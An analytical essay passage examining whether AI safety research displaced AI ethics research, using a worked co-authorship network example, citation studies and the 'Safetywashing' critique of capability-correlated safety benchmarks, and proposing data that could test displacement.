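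Six invented researchers show how the measure works. Ana, Ben and Cara study safety, and each has written a paper with both of the others, which makes three links. Dev, Eve and Finn study ethics. Dev has written with Eve, and Eve with Finn, which makes two more. Cara and Dev once wrote a paper together. Five of the six links stay within a field:

share within a field = 5 ÷ 6 = 83%

Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher stay within safety (75 per cent), and two of the three that involve an ethics researcher stay within ethics (67 per cent). The real figures were 73.5 and 68.2 per cent. Each field's figure is lower than the overall figure because the link between Cara and Dev counts against both fields but only once in the total.

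The real percentages fit this calculation exactly if there are only two groups. But 51 per cent of the authors in the real network were mixed, so the calculation must have ignored their links or assigned them to a side. The 83.1 per cent therefore probably makes the fields look more separate than they are.

In the example, nothing would connect the two fields if either Cara or Dev gave up research. Roytburg and Miller found something similar on a large scale. The 1 per cent of authors with the most links lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the network's fragility therefore comes from a few people who have very many co-authors, and would exist even if the fields had mixed freely.

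Another test shows the distance between the fields more clearly. Within five links, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 per cent, perhaps because ethics researchers come from so many disciplines.

None of this is evidence that one field displaced the other. If both doubled in size and kept the same habits, the share of links within a field would stay at 83 per cent. If Finn lost his job and his link to Eve disappeared, the share would fall to four out of five, or 80 per cent, and the network would look more integrated because ethics had shrunk. Critics of existential-risk research worry about researchers giving up fairness for alignment, but this method would count someone who did so in 2023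 as mixed and record the move as a bridge between the fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They used a language model to score the full texts of almost all their 3,555 papers and classed 95.4 per cent as "disengaged". Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to the other field. This may not be deliberate, since a paper on bias in mortgage decisions, for example, may have no reason to discuss deceptive AI. Only about 1.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.3 per cent of safety papers rejected the other side's approach outright.

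The researchers did not study funding, which they say may be the main cause of the hostility in print. Counting papers would not reveal such a cause.

### Benchmarks that rise with capability

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that when researchers from the two fields engage with each other, they most often discuss what counts as evidence that a system is safe. Researchers in both fields doubt that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure what they are supposed to. Their doubts affect how much the growth in safety papers matters, since 94 per cent of those in Silva's study relied on automated scores.

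*Safetywashing* (2024) makes the most specific version of the criticism. It compares dozens of models and finds that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore build a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

Suppose in past models, every ten-point gain in general knowledge came with an eight-point gain on a test of truthfulness. A company then releases a model that gains ten points in knowledge and nine in truthfulness. It can advertise the nine points, but about eight would probably have come anyway, so its safety researchers can take credit for roughly one.

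The eight-point improvement may still be worth having, because users benefit from fewer false answers whatever the reason. The correlation only shows that the company didn't need a safety team to achieve it. The correlation also isn't evidence about risks that grow with capability, since a more knowledgeable model may be both more truthful and more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

To avoid the problem, *Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research as work on goals that researchers can separate experimentally from general capability improvements. Silva later followed this reasoning and put ordinary reliability research in its own category, which is one reason the study's count of safety papers is fairly low.

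The definition is hard to apply to training on human feedback, which serves both safety and capability. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and capability research. A strict version of the definition might exclude many of the papers in their largest category. A company could then seem to have cut its safety research even though its staff were doing the same work.

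A sensible compromise is to count such papers but judge their results against what a model of the same capability would have scored anyway. Trust and safety teams could do the same. If a new model refuses more harmful requests than the last one, the team should check whether its own changes caused this or the model just became better at understanding what users want.

### Data that would reveal displacement

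To show that one research agenda grew at the other's expense, someone would have to follow the same people and money over several years. Authors are the easiest to follow because their names are public. A researcher could list everyone who published on AI ethics in 2022 and check what they published in 2025. The claim would have support if many had switched to safety and few newcomers had replaced them. If they had instead stopped publishing to work on products, the growth of safety research would not be the cause.

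Comparing university departments that won large grants for existential-risk research with similar departments that narrowly missed them would help show whether this funding reduces the hiring of ethics researchers. If the winners then hired fewer ethics researchers than the departments that missed out, the grants would be the likely reason. If both groups hired them at the same rate, the grants probably added safety research without taking anything from ethics.

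The best evidence from companies would be internal records. Companies would have to release quarterly figures for staff and computing power in trust and safety, AI ethics and alignment research, along with the requests that managers refused and the team that got the resources instead. Evidence of displacement would be managers repeatedly turning down one safety team in order to supply another.
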